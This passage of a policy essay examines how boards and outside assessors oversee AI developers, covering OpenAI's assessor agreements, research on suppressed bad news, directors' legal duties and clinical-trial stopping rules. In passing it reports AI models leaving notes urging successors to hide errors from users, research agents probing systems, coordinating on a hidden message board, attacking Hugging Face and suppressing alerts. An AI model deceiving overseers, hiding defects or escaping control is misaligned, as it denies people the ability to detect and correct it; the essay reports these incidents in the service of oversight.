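| Disagreements | Apollo may disclose a refused confirmation and explain the effect of redactions | Unclear | The planned second assessment depends on agreeing its scope | Unclear |
| Payment | Paid | Paid | Unpaid, but may accept computing credits | Unpaid, but may accept computing credits |

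Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training. An assessor can compare checkpoints to see when a behaviour began and whether the rewards encouraged it.

Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The question includes successor models because GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training that advised future versions to hide errors from users, according to an earlier OpenAI disclosure reported in UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

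OpenAI may withhold material from Apollo Research because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Apollo's main protection is the right to explain publicly what it could not examine, which its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring tool was switched off for a weekend. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo has independent evidence, such as a gap in the tool's logs. If OpenAI refuses and Apollo has no such evidence, readers will learn that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how this limits Apollo's conclusions, but not that it concerned the monitoring.

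Goodfire's work is closer to consulting. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve models. Mowshowitz thought the arrangement closely resembled contract work, and relayed a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. The work may well make models safer, but a committee that wants a second opinion on management's claims should give more weight to the other three.

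METR has the most freedom within its subject, since it can set its own priorities and change its experiments as it learns. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive" than METR had proposed. METR had wanted to analyse internal incidents, such as the Hugging Face breach, but the agreed assessment covers a single training run. Mowshowitz reports that a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring has only preliminary agreement.

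### The dispute over employee-like access

Critics of the agreements objected most to the limits on assessors' conversations with employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

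This last rule could do the most damage to oversight. An employee may go to an outsider because her manager has ignored a warning, and under the rule her employer would find out that she had tried. OpenAI had also just dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom said he was dismissed over his communication with METR. An employee would need unusual confidence in the company to approach an assessor under this rule.

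One of the three, Tomek Korbak, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Another, Mikita Balesni, recalled that in his last week at OpenAI he saw outside evaluators negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why there was anything to negotiate when Altman had already made a public commitment. Both men are in dispute with the company, but they saw its dealings with assessors from the inside.

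Mother Jones objected that OpenAI can often approve each member of an assessor's team and choose whom the team talks to. The magazine disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. Nathan Calvin of Encode thought the agreements were reasonable if OpenAI treated them as a first step, but considered METR's scope extremely narrow.

In a statement to NPR, OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation. Spokeswoman Gaby Raila said the company expected to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that there is a process for getting company statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that mattered most for current safety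 claims.

OpenAI's access falls short of Altman's words. An employee who could talk only to approved colleagues and had no Slack could not do most office jobs. Some limits are still reasonable, because Slack contains personal conversations and commercial secrets, and a small team given all of it might spend its six weeks reading. OpenAI could address much of the criticism without opening everything, for instance by letting any employee speak to an assessor in confidence and letting assessors search messages about a particular incident.

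An oversight committee would also want to know whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, but as Mowshowitz points out, none of the four assessments tests this. Transluce's planned second visit comes closest, because OpenAI intends to share information then about how test results affect decisions to release a model.

### What the committee would hear

The Safety and Security Committee will have access to the assessors' full reports and can talk to the assessors directly, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). This may be the arrangement's most valuable term, because the committee would see what is redacted for the public and would not have to rely on managers alone to describe the risks. A part-time member with no staff could ask METR about its main concerns and get an answer from someone who had spent weeks examining the evidence.

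The benefit of outside assessment depends on what the assessors look for. In the months before the Hugging Face breach, METR's assessment could have helped with one of the warnings. The research model behind most of the attack had increasingly probed the surrounding computer systems over a training run, and an outsider who searched that run for misbehaviour might have noticed. Apollo might also have found the agents' message board through its question about internal use.

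But on June 27 the important information was with the on-call staff who had found the board and advised against stopping the test. Neither assessor would have had an obvious reason to read their notes. An assessor with a right to see all incident reports would have had a much better chance of finding that information, but the agreement omits roughly this part of METR's proposal.

Even a clear report would not by itself stop a test. If METR had told OpenAI on July 6, five days before the agents attacked Hugging Face, that the agents could still contact each other, managers could have kept the evaluation switched off. The committee might also have ordered this, if its approval right covers testing. METR could only have warned them and published something after OpenAI had had time to make repairs and redactions.

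### The White House Accord

OpenAI presented the November agreements partly as a way to meet its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which include independent assessments of its safety controls, according to ITPro. Six companies signed the Accord with President Trump on September 29, 2026. They promised independent safety committees, and the Accord also covers internal controls and an outside auditor, according to the Associated Press. Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but it is voluntary and has no legal force.

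Because the companies are policing themselves, each will presumably choose and pay its own auditor. The findings would naturally go to the new board committee. If that committee ignores them, nobody can sue to enforce the Accord, although a company that broke a promise made at the White House would face questions about it.

The Accord also seems to call for different work from most of what OpenAI has arranged. Auditors of internal controls would check, for example, whether a named person has the authority to halt an evaluation and whether staff know who that is. Apollo and METR will mainly study models. They might discover a weak control in the process, but a company could pass both assessments and still have nobody on call who is allowed to stop a run.

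### Audits under state bills and European rules

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits of AI developers from 2028. A legal requirement has an advantage over the agreements at OpenAI because a developer cannot cancel the audit after an embarrassing result. But annual audits can be too slow to catch a problem as it develops. OpenAI's agents posted their first known message in May 2026 and attacked Hugging Face in July, so an annual audit could easily have missed the whole episode. Annual audits are better suited to finding lasting weaknesses, such as the unclear rules about who could pause and restart work at OpenAI.

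Two California bills introduced in 2025 approach the subject differently. AB 1405, in its original form, would require auditors to enrol with a state agency and would let people report an auditor's misconduct. This could help a developer or committee avoid an incompetent auditor, but it would not oblige anyone to act on an auditor's findings.

SB 813, as introduced, would have the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, and a developer that obtained it would gain some protection in lawsuits over injury or property damage. The certifier could withdraw certification from a model that no longer met its requirements. It could not order the developer to stop, but losing legal protection would give managers a financial reason to fix the problem. Developers could look for the most lenient certifier, so the scheme would depend on the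 attorney general's willingness to remove certifiers that approved models too readily.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, deals most directly with responsibility inside a company. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories promise to assign responsibility for overseeing how the company manages serious risks, managing those risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. Oversight can go to the board or to another suitable independent body, and assurance can come from internal or external auditors. Everyone with one of these responsibilities should have the staff, money and information to carry it out. A committee without its own analysts could reasonably cite this provision when asking for some.

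The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators to test the most capable models. It makes exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for developers that search for a qualified evaluator but cannot find one. The developer appoints the evaluators and reports its risk assessment to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer and require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Of the rules discussed here, only the European ones put an outside finding before a public authority that can take a model off the market. This power is much less useful against a model that has never been on the market, such as the one that led the attack on Hugging Face.

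## Why a body that knows of a defect may not act

A committee can have good evidence of a defect and the power to stop the work, and still let it continue. Sometimes this is the right decision, because delays are expensive and many defects never hurt anyone. A simple model of the choice helps distinguish a sensible decision not to intervene from a failure of oversight.

### When a committee should intervene

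Suppose an AI model has a known defect. If the developer releases it now, the defect will cause serious harm with probability p. The harm would cost L, counting everyone it affects, and a delay long enough to repair the defect would cost C. The committee should intervene when

p × L > C

For example, if a delay would cost $50 million and the harm it would prevent would cost $1 billion, the committee should intervene whenever the probability of harm is above 5%. A delay can therefore be worthwhile even when the defect will probably never hurt anyone.

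Committee members may see different figures when they consider their own position. Let a be the share of the delay's cost that falls on them, and b their share of the loss. Both can include reputation, friendships and future appointments as well as money. Their own interests favour intervention only when

p × b × L > a × C

If a delay would cost society $50 million and the harm it prevents would cost $1 billion, society gains from the delay when the probability of harm is above 5%. If the members bear 1% of the delay's cost and 0.2% of the loss, the delay costs them $500,000 and the harm would cost them $2 million, so they gain from intervening only when the probability is above 25%. Between 5% and 25%, a delay would benefit society but not the members.

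The executives who ran Canada's Phoenix project faced a similar imbalance, since a delay would have disrupted their own plans, while other public servants suffered most of the pay errors. People do not always follow their interests, and the imbalance can also favor delay. A member who owns no shares but expects public blame for any accident might demand delays that do more harm than good.

The basic formula assumes that intervention works. If a delay has only an even chance of leading to a successful repair, the expected benefit halves and the threshold in the example rises from 5% to 10%. Members who doubt that managers will obey them therefore have a reason not to intervene, even if they care only about the public.

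C is also hard for a committee to check, particularly when managers include in it the risk that a less careful rival will get ahead.

### What silence from managers is worth

Committees often have to make decisions without having heard of any serious problem. This is more reassuring if managers normally pass on bad news.

Suppose that 20 of every 100 projects have a serious defect and that managers never raise a false alarm. If managers report 90% of the defects, the committee hears about 18 of them. It hears nothing about the other 82 projects, two of which are defective, so a project without a warning has a 2.4% chance of being defective.

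If managers report only 50% of the defects, ten defective projects reach the committee without a warning, along with the same 80 sound ones. The risk is now 10 in 90, or 11.1%. In general, if d is the share of projects with a serious defect and r is the share of defects that managers report, then

risk after silence = d × (1 − r) ÷ (1 − d × r)

A committee with a risk threshold of 5% should accept silence if managers report 90% of defects, and investigate if they report only 50%. If it believes the rate is 90% when it is really 50%, it can follow its own rule correctly and still let the project proceed at more than twice the risk it meant to accept. With these figures, managers would have to report at least 79% of defects for silence to bring the risk below the threshold.

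Small omissions at each level of management can keep about half of serious problems from reaching a committee. If a warning has to pass through three levels, and people at each level pass on 80% of the serious problems they hear about, only 51% reach the committee. At OpenAI, news of the agents' message board apparently did not reach even the leaders responsible for incidents.

Real reporting rates are hard to measure. *Positive Psychology in Information Technology Project Management* cites 2007 research by Snow and colleagues, who found that more than 60% of the project status reports they examined were biased, generally toward optimism. A biased report may still mention the most serious defect, so this figure does not give a value for r, but it does make 90% look like a generous assumption.

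### Why employees hold back bad news

In *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under*, Smith, Keil and Depledge (2001) used an experiment to test why people are reluctant to report that a software project is in trouble. Among other things, they varied how much damage would follow if a participant kept quiet and the project failed. They also distinguished reporting to someone inside the organisation from reporting to an outsider.

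Participants who thought the bad news ought to be reported felt more personal responsibility to report it, but only inside the organisation. An engineer who feels obliged to tell her manager about a flaw may therefore feel no such obligation towards an outside assessor such as METR, even if METR is working in the same building. A board committee is somewhere in between, because it belongs to the organisation but not to her normal chain of command.

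Other researchers later repeated the experiment almost exactly and confirmed this link between judgement and responsibility. But in their version, participants who felt more responsible were more reluctant to tell someone in their chain of command, whereas in the original they were less reluctant. It is therefore unclear whether a company would hear more bad news just by persuading staff that safety was everyone's responsibility.

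Employees may also believe their own optimistic reports. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Compensate For Overoptimistic Project Leaders*, Keil, Smith and two colleagues reviewed 14 studies of project reporting in which at least one of them had taken part. They wrote that people can be overconfident, put a positive spin on whatever they report, or come from a culture that discourages bad news. They also wrote that complex projects "fail one day at a time", usually after many warning signs. Someone who reports on such a project every week can find a reason each time to wait for the next report.

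Keil, Smith and colleagues (2004), in *Why didn't somebody tell me?*, observed that senior managers sometimes take months or even years to become fully aware of what has gone wrong with a large project. They ran another experiment on willingness to report, in which they considered organisational climate and information asymmetry, meaning that an employee knows something her superiors cannot easily discover. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers may have affected the climate there.

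### Warnings that arrive and have no effect

Phoenix's executives received warnings and launched the system anyway. Researchers call it the deaf effect when a decision-maker fails to respond to a warning they have received. *A Study of the Nature of the Deaf Effect Response* (Cuellar, 2007) reports that Keil and Robey introduced the term in 2001 after studying information systems auditors, who described organisations that did not act on their reports of major problems.

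Much of the later research concerns the person who reports the bad news. In *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects*, Cuellar, Keil and Johnson (2006) varied an auditor's credibility in a role-playing experiment. Participants considered the warning more relevant when the auditor was credible, and those who considered it relevant were more willing to change course. The reporter's gender also affected how relevant the warning seemed, although it was unrelated to whether the project was in trouble.

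In a related experiment, Cuellar asked 105 undergraduates to play a project leader who had just received a report of serious problems and had to choose between putting the system into use and holding it for more testing. He varied the reporter's credibility and whether reporting such problems was part of the reporter's job. Both affected how relevant the students thought the report was. Their decisions also depended on how much risk they saw and how willing they were to take risks.

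*The Role of a Bad News Reporter in Information Technology Project Escalation* (Lee, Cuellar and colleagues, 2014) likewise found that people ignored bad news from someone who was not credible or had no formal role in reporting it. Men ignored the warning more often than women because they were less likely to perceive a risk and more willing to take one. Cuellar's dissertation, *An Examination of the Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting* (2009), reported that people ignore bad news more often in a highly politicised workplace.

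These findings suggest a danger at an AI developer. A programmer using a model to write unrelated software may notice that it is behaving strangely and have the logs to prove it, but managers could give her less attention than they would give a member of the safety team who brought them the same logs.

### Partners, opponents and the wording of a warning

Managers sometimes ignore a warning even when it comes from someone with a formal role and a good reputation, such as an internal auditor. Nuijten (2012), in *Deaf Effect for Risk Warnings*, examined why, and suspected that it mattered whether managers saw the auditor as a partner who wanted to help or as an opponent who wanted to expose their failures.

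*Collaborative Partner or Opponent* (Nuijten, Keil and Commandeur, 2016) reported two experiments on this idea, and *Psychologische valkuilen bij grote IT-projecten* (Nuijten and Commandeur, 2016) described them in more detail. In the first experiment, 200 people taking information management courses at Dutch universities read about a software project expected to earn €60 million and an internal auditor who had found large gaps in its testing. The researchers randomly varied whether the auditor had previously been the project manager's partner or opponent, and whether the warning described the possible outcomes as gains or losses.

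| Wording | If the project continues | If it stops now |
|---|---|---|
| Gains | One chance in three of earning €60 million, two in three of earning nothing | It earns €20 million |
| Losses | One chance in three of meeting the €60 million target, two in three of falling €60 million short | It falls €40 million short |

The two rows describe the same project, yet participants were more willing to continue after reading about losses than about gains. This fits earlier findings that people take more risks to avoid a loss. Participants were also more willing to continue when they saw the auditor as an opponent rather than a partner. The regression coefficients for willingness to continue were −0.38 for seeing the auditor as a partner and −0.33 for the gains wording, both significant at p < 0.001.

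Whether the auditor was a partner or an opponent made a large difference when the warning was about gains, but participants tended to continue in either case when it was about losses. This is a problem for safety staff, because a warning about a dangerous model is naturally about losses.

Calling these participants "deaf" is slightly unfair. Continuing and stopping both had an expected value of €20 million, so the participants had no financial reason to prefer either. The experiment is good evidence that relationships and wording influence a close decision, but weaker evidence that they would lead someone to ignore a warning when stopping was clearly better.

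The second experiment, with 134 executive master's students, varied perceived control, meaning the manager's belief that she can influence how the project turns out. For instance, the project's experts were either close by and easy to reach or far away. Participants with more perceived control were more willing to continue (a coefficient of 0.36) and reacted more strongly to whether the auditor was a partner or an opponent.

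Nuijten and Commandeur cite earlier research in which visible management controls made people feel more in control and take more risks. Plans, progress charts and regular reports, of which Phoenix had plenty, could therefore make a manager less receptive to a warning. The two researchers also describe a "completion effect", in which people keep paying for the last step of a project because they think it is 90% finished. The Phoenix executives may have thought this way in February 2016, though their emails do not establish it.

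An oversight committee can be on either side of these experiments, since it receives warnings from staff and assessors and has to deliver its own to managers. At Axon, the ethics board had voted against the armed drone only weeks before its chair begged the chief executive not to announce a larger plan. By then the chief executive may have regarded the board as an opponent, which would have made even a good argument less effective.

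### Directors who think they are alone in their doubts

Sutskever deliberately stayed silent for a long time about removing Altman because he was waiting for a board less friendly to Altman. Directors can also stay quiet because they misjudge what their colleagues think.

Westphal and Bednar (2005), in *Pluralistic ignorance in corporate boards and firms' strategic persistence*, surveyed outside directors of medium-sized American companies. They found that when a company performed badly, its outside directors tended to underestimate how many of their colleagues shared their concerns about its strategy. This misjudgment, known as pluralistic ignorance, made them less likely to raise those concerns in a board meeting, and the board was then less likely to change the strategy.

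The survey covered more than 200 public companies, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review. Westphal told the magazine that "each individual doesn't want to be the first to speak up", so nobody does. The magazine gave the example of a small Denver charity whose board spent months discussing an illegal needle exchange. Its vice president, Mary Seawell, was uncomfortable with breaking the law but thought nobody agreed with her. When she finally objected, several other members quickly said they had been uncomfortable too.

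The same thing could happen on a safety committee. Four of its five members might privately want to delay a model, but if each believes that the others are satisfied, the committee can still approve the launch. The minutes would record no disagreement, so an outsider who read them might conclude that the committee had found the evidence reassuring.

Westphal and Bednar also found that the problem was worse when outside directors differed in gender, education and professional background, and when few of them were friends. This is surprising because people usually blame a board's silence on its members being too close. It also creates a difficulty for AI oversight committees, which need several kinds of expertise. A computer scientist, a general and a former company lawyer may notice different problems, but they may find it harder to guess what the others are thinking. The finding is a reason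 for members to get to know each other rather than for committees to appoint similar people.

The survey covered real directors, an advantage over classroom experiments. But it concerned poor business performance, which a board can discuss over several quarters. A dangerous model may come to a committee a week before launch, when members have less time to discover each other's doubts.

### Why a stricter board may hear less

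Independence can reduce what a board learns. Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira explain why in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007), using an economic model of what a chief executive chooses to tell directors.

1. The chief executive knows something about the company's options that the board does not, and decides whether to share it.
2. If he shares it, the board can give him better advice, which he values.
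3. The same information makes the board more likely to intervene, because it now knows better when he is wrong.
4. He prefers to make the decisions himself, so he shares the information only if the advice is worth more to him than the control he risks losing.

An example with invented numbers shows why a chief executive may tell a friendly board more than a strict one. Suppose he gains 10 from good advice and loses 40 if the board overrules him. An informed friendly board overrules him 10% of the time, an expected loss of 4, so he tells it what he knows. An informed strict board overrules him 50% of the time, an expected loss of 20, so he keeps quiet. Shareholders may therefore do better with the friendly board, even though it is less willing to act on what it hears.

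This result assumes that the chief executive controls the flow of information, values the board's advice, dislikes interference, and can withhold information with little risk of punishment. If directors can learn the same facts from employees or an outside assessor, he gains much less by withholding them.

The model also describes a board that mainly protects shareholders' money. An AI committee that only judges safety gives managers less reason to be candid. They might want advice on how to fix an AI model, but if they expect only permission to launch, they could tell even a friendly committee little. If a committee is so friendly that managers tell it everything, it may be unwilling to refuse a launch.

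Toner's complaint that OpenAI's board learned of ChatGPT from Twitter looks like an example of the model, but the testimony does not establish that Altman kept quiet because he feared a strict board. He may have thought the release was unimportant. A proper test of the model would compare what managers told friendly and strict boards about similar problems.

### Directors' legal duty to monitor

Legal liability could correct the imbalance in the intervention model by making directors pay for harm they ignored. Delaware law matters most because both Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are Delaware corporations. Since a 1996 case about Caremark, a health care company, Delaware's courts have recognised that directors have a duty to monitor their company. They can breach it by failing to set up any system for reporting and oversight, or by setting one up and consciously failing to use it.

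The most important modern ruling, Marchand v. Barnhill, arose after listeria in Blue Bell's ice cream killed three customers. The company had to recall all its products, close its factories for months and accept expensive rescue financing, as Mondaq describes. A stockholder sued the directors. He alleged that inspections before the outbreak had found increasingly severe food safety problems, but there was no record that the board had ever discussed them.

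A lower court dismissed the claim because it thought the plaintiff was complaining that Blue Bell's reporting system was ineffective, not that the company had none. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the decision in June 2019. According to JD Supra, the court observed that the board had no food safety committee, no regular process for managers to report on food safety, and no schedule for discussing it. Managers had received test reports showing listeria in some plants.

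Directors have wide discretion in designing a monitoring system, but the court held that they must at least "try", as quoted in *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill*. Blue Bell's directors argued that government inspectors already monitored food safety. The court rejected this argument because obeying regulators did not mean the board had its own system, according to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019). By the same reasoning, an AI developer's board probably could not rely entirely on an outside audit.

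The court also found that one director was not independent because of his "very warm and thick personal ties" to the family of Blue Bell's chief executive, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2019). Friendship with the chief executive gives a director a reason to suppress doubts about management. This does not contradict Westphal and Bednar, who studied friendships among the outside directors themselves, which may help a director voice such doubts.

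Two years later, Delaware's Court of Chancery applied Marchand in a case about Boeing. Two of the company's 737 MAX airliners had crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Stockholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and no regular way to hear about it. They also alleged that directors had failed to respond properly to the first crash, which was an obvious warning. The judge let both claims against the directors proceed. The parties settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid, so no court decided whether the directors had breached their duty.

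Neither ruling makes such cases easy to win. Morris James' *Delaware Supreme Court Revives Fiduciary Duty Claims in Derivative Lawsuit* describes the bar as high but "not insurmountable", and Jones Day saw no "sea change" in the law. Stockholders must give specific facts at the start of the case, often before they have seen the directors' emails. They must also show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty and were not merely careless.

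It is especially hard to prove that a board ignored a warning. Suppose one board never discusses whether its company can monitor its AI agents. Another hears about a serious flaw in the monitoring, discusses it for 20 minutes and accepts managers' promise to fix it after launch. The second board knew more and perhaps made a worse decision, but its minutes record a discussion and a reason, and courts are reluctant to punish directors for a business judgement that turned out badly. The first board may be in more legal danger because it has no record of discussing the issue.

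The law therefore gives directors a strong reason to create committees, schedules and minutes, and a weaker reason to stop a launch. A company with eleven committees, as Phoenix had, could easily prove that it had some kind of system. Such a system is still an improvement on Blue Bell, since a board that must regularly ask about safety is more likely to hear of a problem.

The duty also protects the company more than the public. Stockholders normally sue on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. A person harmed by an AI model would need to bring a different kind of lawsuit. The duty applies to directors, so it does not directly cover Anthropic's trustees or an outside advisory panel.

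### From experiments to AI developers

In most of the experiments, each participant made one decision about an imaginary project. They could not lose a job, a friendship or valuable shares, so the pressure to keep quiet is probably stronger at a real AI developer. But real committees can also ask questions, call in an expert and postpone the decision, which the participants could not do. The direction of these results is therefore more trustworthy than their size. Keil also worked on many of the studies discussed here, so they are not entirely independent of each other.

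Software projects resemble AI development in that the quality of the work is hard to judge until someone tests it, experts disagree and deadlines are important. But the participants in the Dutch experiments were weighing an organisation's money, while a dangerous model may harm people outside the company. That prospect might make managers more attentive to a warning, or it might make them less attentive because they would bear less of the loss.

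Most of the evidence about oversight at AI developers in 2025 and 2026 comes from testimony, incident reports and lawsuits. These sources are much closer to real decisions than a classroom exercise is, but it is hard to identify a cause from them. For example, several explanations above fit OpenAI's restart of its hacking tests.

AI agents can also filter out bad news, but these studies all assume that a person decides whether to pass it on. If agents suppress alerts, as some of OpenAI's were able to do, a defect can stay hidden even when every employee reports everything she sees. In the worked example, the risk after silence would still be 11.1% if agents hid half the defects from honest managers.

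## Design features that help a committee act

If managers, employees and even AI agents can hold back bad news, a committee needs its own ways of finding it. It also needs rules that make it easier to stop a launch that is days away when members have doubts. Few of the features discussed here have had a real test at an AI developer, so much of the evidence comes from medicine, banking and social media.

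### Direct access to staff and records

A committee that can question employees and read original records does not have to wait for managers to report a defect. Part-time members cannot search a company's records themselves, so someone has to do it for them. *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes that AI developers set up a permanent team of employees to check how well managers control risks. The team's head would report to the board's audit committee, and senior managers would not be allowed to interfere with its work.

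An internal audit team would tell directors how far they can trust managers' reports. For instance, a chief risk officer might report that the company monitors every AI agent its staff use. An internal auditor could compare the list of agents with the monitoring logs and find that a tenth of the agents are missing from the logs.

In 2023 Schuett found no public sign that OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic had an internal audit team, although most public companies have one and the EU requires banks to have one. He cites a survey in which 86% of 51 experts agreed that these developers should have one. The survey only measures opinion, and Schuett admits that there is little empirical evidence for the benefits. An audit team also costs money and slows other people's work. A committee would have to check that its auditors carry out the audits they plan, since Phoenix's internal auditors carried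 out none of theirs.

Schuett suggests that whistleblowers could also take their concerns to this team. That may suit employees who feel a duty to report a problem to someone within their company but not to an outsider. The team would have to sort serious warnings from complaints about office politics, and some managers would resent employees going around them.

Outside auditors need good access too. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, think auditors can reasonably work inside a developer under confidentiality agreements, as long as the agreements are public so that readers can see what an auditor was not free to tell them. An auditor who negotiates alone with each developer will find it hard to insist on public agreements, so the paper proposes an independent board, with industry participation, to set audit standards and keep them up to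 date.

### Staff, budget and secure terms

Axon paid the members of its ethics board $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended and their travel costs. The board met officially twice a year, with informal contact in between. That was enough to study face recognition over a year, especially because the Policing Project supplied staff. But an AI developer can train, test and release a model between two such meetings. A safety committee could keep part-time members if it had a few full-time analysts who answered to its chair rather than the company's managers.

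Analysts cost little compared with a large developer's other expenses, but it is harder to stop the company from cutting their budget after the committee makes an unwelcome decision. A developer could pay several years of funding into a trust in advance, as Meta does for its Oversight Board.

Members also need to know that they will not lose their seats for a decision the company dislikes. Yoshino and Lemos recommend removal only for cause and fixed terms that end in different years, so that the company cannot replace everyone at once. They criticise Anthropic's one-year terms for trustees, although sitting trustees choose the new ones, so the company cannot simply decline to renew a troublesome trustee. Secure terms also make a bad appointment harder to correct. Google closed an outside AI council in 2019, a week after announcing it, because of protests against two of its members. With protected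 three-year terms, Google would have had to keep both members or break its own rules.

In the best-known statistical study of a related question, *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) built an index of how strong and independent risk management was at large American bank holding companies. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive and well paid compared with the chief executive. It also scored higher if its board's risk committee met often and had members with financial experience.

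Banks with higher scores before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and lower tail risk (the risk of very large losses) during the crisis. From 1995 to 2010, banks with a higher score in one year also tended to have lower tail risk the next year.

This evidence is useful, but it does not prove that strong risk officers made banks safer. They were not assigned to banks at random, and a cautious chief executive might both hire a powerful risk officer and avoid risky mortgages. The study uses statistical controls to reduce this problem, but none fully measures how cautious a bank's leaders are. The index also combines several features, so it is hard to tell which one matters. Finally, a bank that takes too much risk loses its own money, whereas the harm from a dangerous AI model may fall mostly on people outside the company. The study gives some support for expertise, frequent meetings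 and senior risk staff, but it provides little evidence on whether a committee with these advantages would stop a launch.

### Stopping rules in clinical trials

Medicine has the most developed system for deciding when to stop. In many drug trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking the new drug, and the company does not see each group's results while the trial is running. This is called blinding, and it prevents people's hopes from influencing the results, but someone still has to check during the trial whether the drug is killing people.

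A clinical trial's data monitoring committee, also called a data safety monitoring board, usually consists of doctors and at least one statistician who do not otherwise work on the trial. At planned points, a statistician gives the committee unblinded interim data that show results separately for patients on the new drug and those in the comparison group. The committee then recommends that the trial continue, change or stop.

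Committee members cannot stop a trial as soon as one group looks worse, because repeated checks raise the risk of a false alarm. Medical researchers commonly accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when none exists. If a committee applies this standard separately at each of five checks, the overall risk rises to about 14%.

The O'Brien–Fleming method solves this by demanding very strong evidence early and less later. At each look, the statistician calculates Z, the difference between the groups divided by its standard error (a measure of how much the difference would vary by chance). With K equally spaced looks, the trial crosses the boundary at look k when the size of Z, whichever group is doing better, is at least

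C × √(K ÷ k)

For five looks and an overall false-alarm rate of 5%, C is about 2.04.

| Look | Share of the data collected | Boundary for Z | Equivalent p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.0085 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 0.041 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two treatments were equally good. A Z of 2.5 would be enough to stop at the fourth look but not at the second.

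Committees treat these boundaries as strong but non-binding guidance. They may also accept weaker evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. But because members agreed on the boundary before they knew which drug was doing worse, anyone who wants to continue after the trial crosses it has to explain why.

Stopping a trial badly can also do harm. Nissen (2006), in *ADAPT*, criticised how researchers ended a trial of two painkillers for preventing Alzheimer's disease. They stopped it early, after news of heart problems in other trials, without the rigorous procedures he considered necessary. He concluded that nobody could reliably interpret the data, so the patients had taken risks in a trial that could no longer answer its question.

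### The VIGOR trial

In January 1999 the drug company Merck began a trial called VIGOR, which compared its painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, with an older painkiller, naproxen. The 8,076 patients had rheumatoid arthritis. Merck wanted to show that rofecoxib caused fewer stomach problems, and it planned to continue the trial until a set number of patients had developed them. The trial began without a standard procedure for collecting information about heart problems, and its monitoring committee had no cardiologist.

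By November 1, 79 of about 4,000 patients on rofecoxib had died or had serious heart problems, compared with 41 of about 4,000 on naproxen. The committee discussed the excess later that month. According to its minutes, it found the trend disconcerting but noted that the number of events was small. The members voted to continue and to meet again in a month. In December they heard that the risk was still about twice as high on rofecoxib. They again let the trial continue, but told Merck to plan an analysis of the heart problems before it ended.

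The numbers were less small than they sound. Because the two groups were nearly equal in size, a rough calculation gives

Z ≈ (79 − 41) ÷ √(79 + 41) ≈ 3.5

With O'Brien–Fleming boundaries and five looks, this would have justified stopping at any look after the first. The comparison is only illustrative, because the committee had no boundary for heart problems and checking many outcomes makes it more likely that one will look bad by chance. But that is a reason to choose the important outcomes in advance, and heart problems were an obvious candidate because people with rheumatoid arthritis already have a higher risk of them.

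A better argument for continuing was that the trial had no placebo group, so either rofecoxib might have been causing heart attacks or naproxen might have been preventing them. Merck later favoured the second explanation. Berman (2021), in *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration*, quotes a US Food and Drug Administration reviewer who pointed out that no placebo-controlled trial of naproxen supported it. Naproxen was safer for the heart either way, so the explanation hardly mattered to someone choosing between the two drugs.

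Rofecoxib roughly halved serious stomach problems, some of which can be fatal. The committee had to weigh this benefit against the heart problems, and continuing was not absurd. But the committee could have asked for a cardiologist, told the FDA or insisted that Merck warn the patients.

By the end of the trial, 0.4% of patients on rofecoxib had suffered heart attacks, compared with 0.1% on naproxen. Berman reports that in the data Merck gave the FDA, the risk of a cardiovascular event was 2.37 times as high on rofecoxib, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.39 to 4.06. Merck had stopped counting heart problems a month before it stopped counting stomach problems, and the published article left out three heart attacks in the rofecoxib group during that month. The committee got the analysis it had asked for, but the earlier cutoff for heart problems made the drug look safer.

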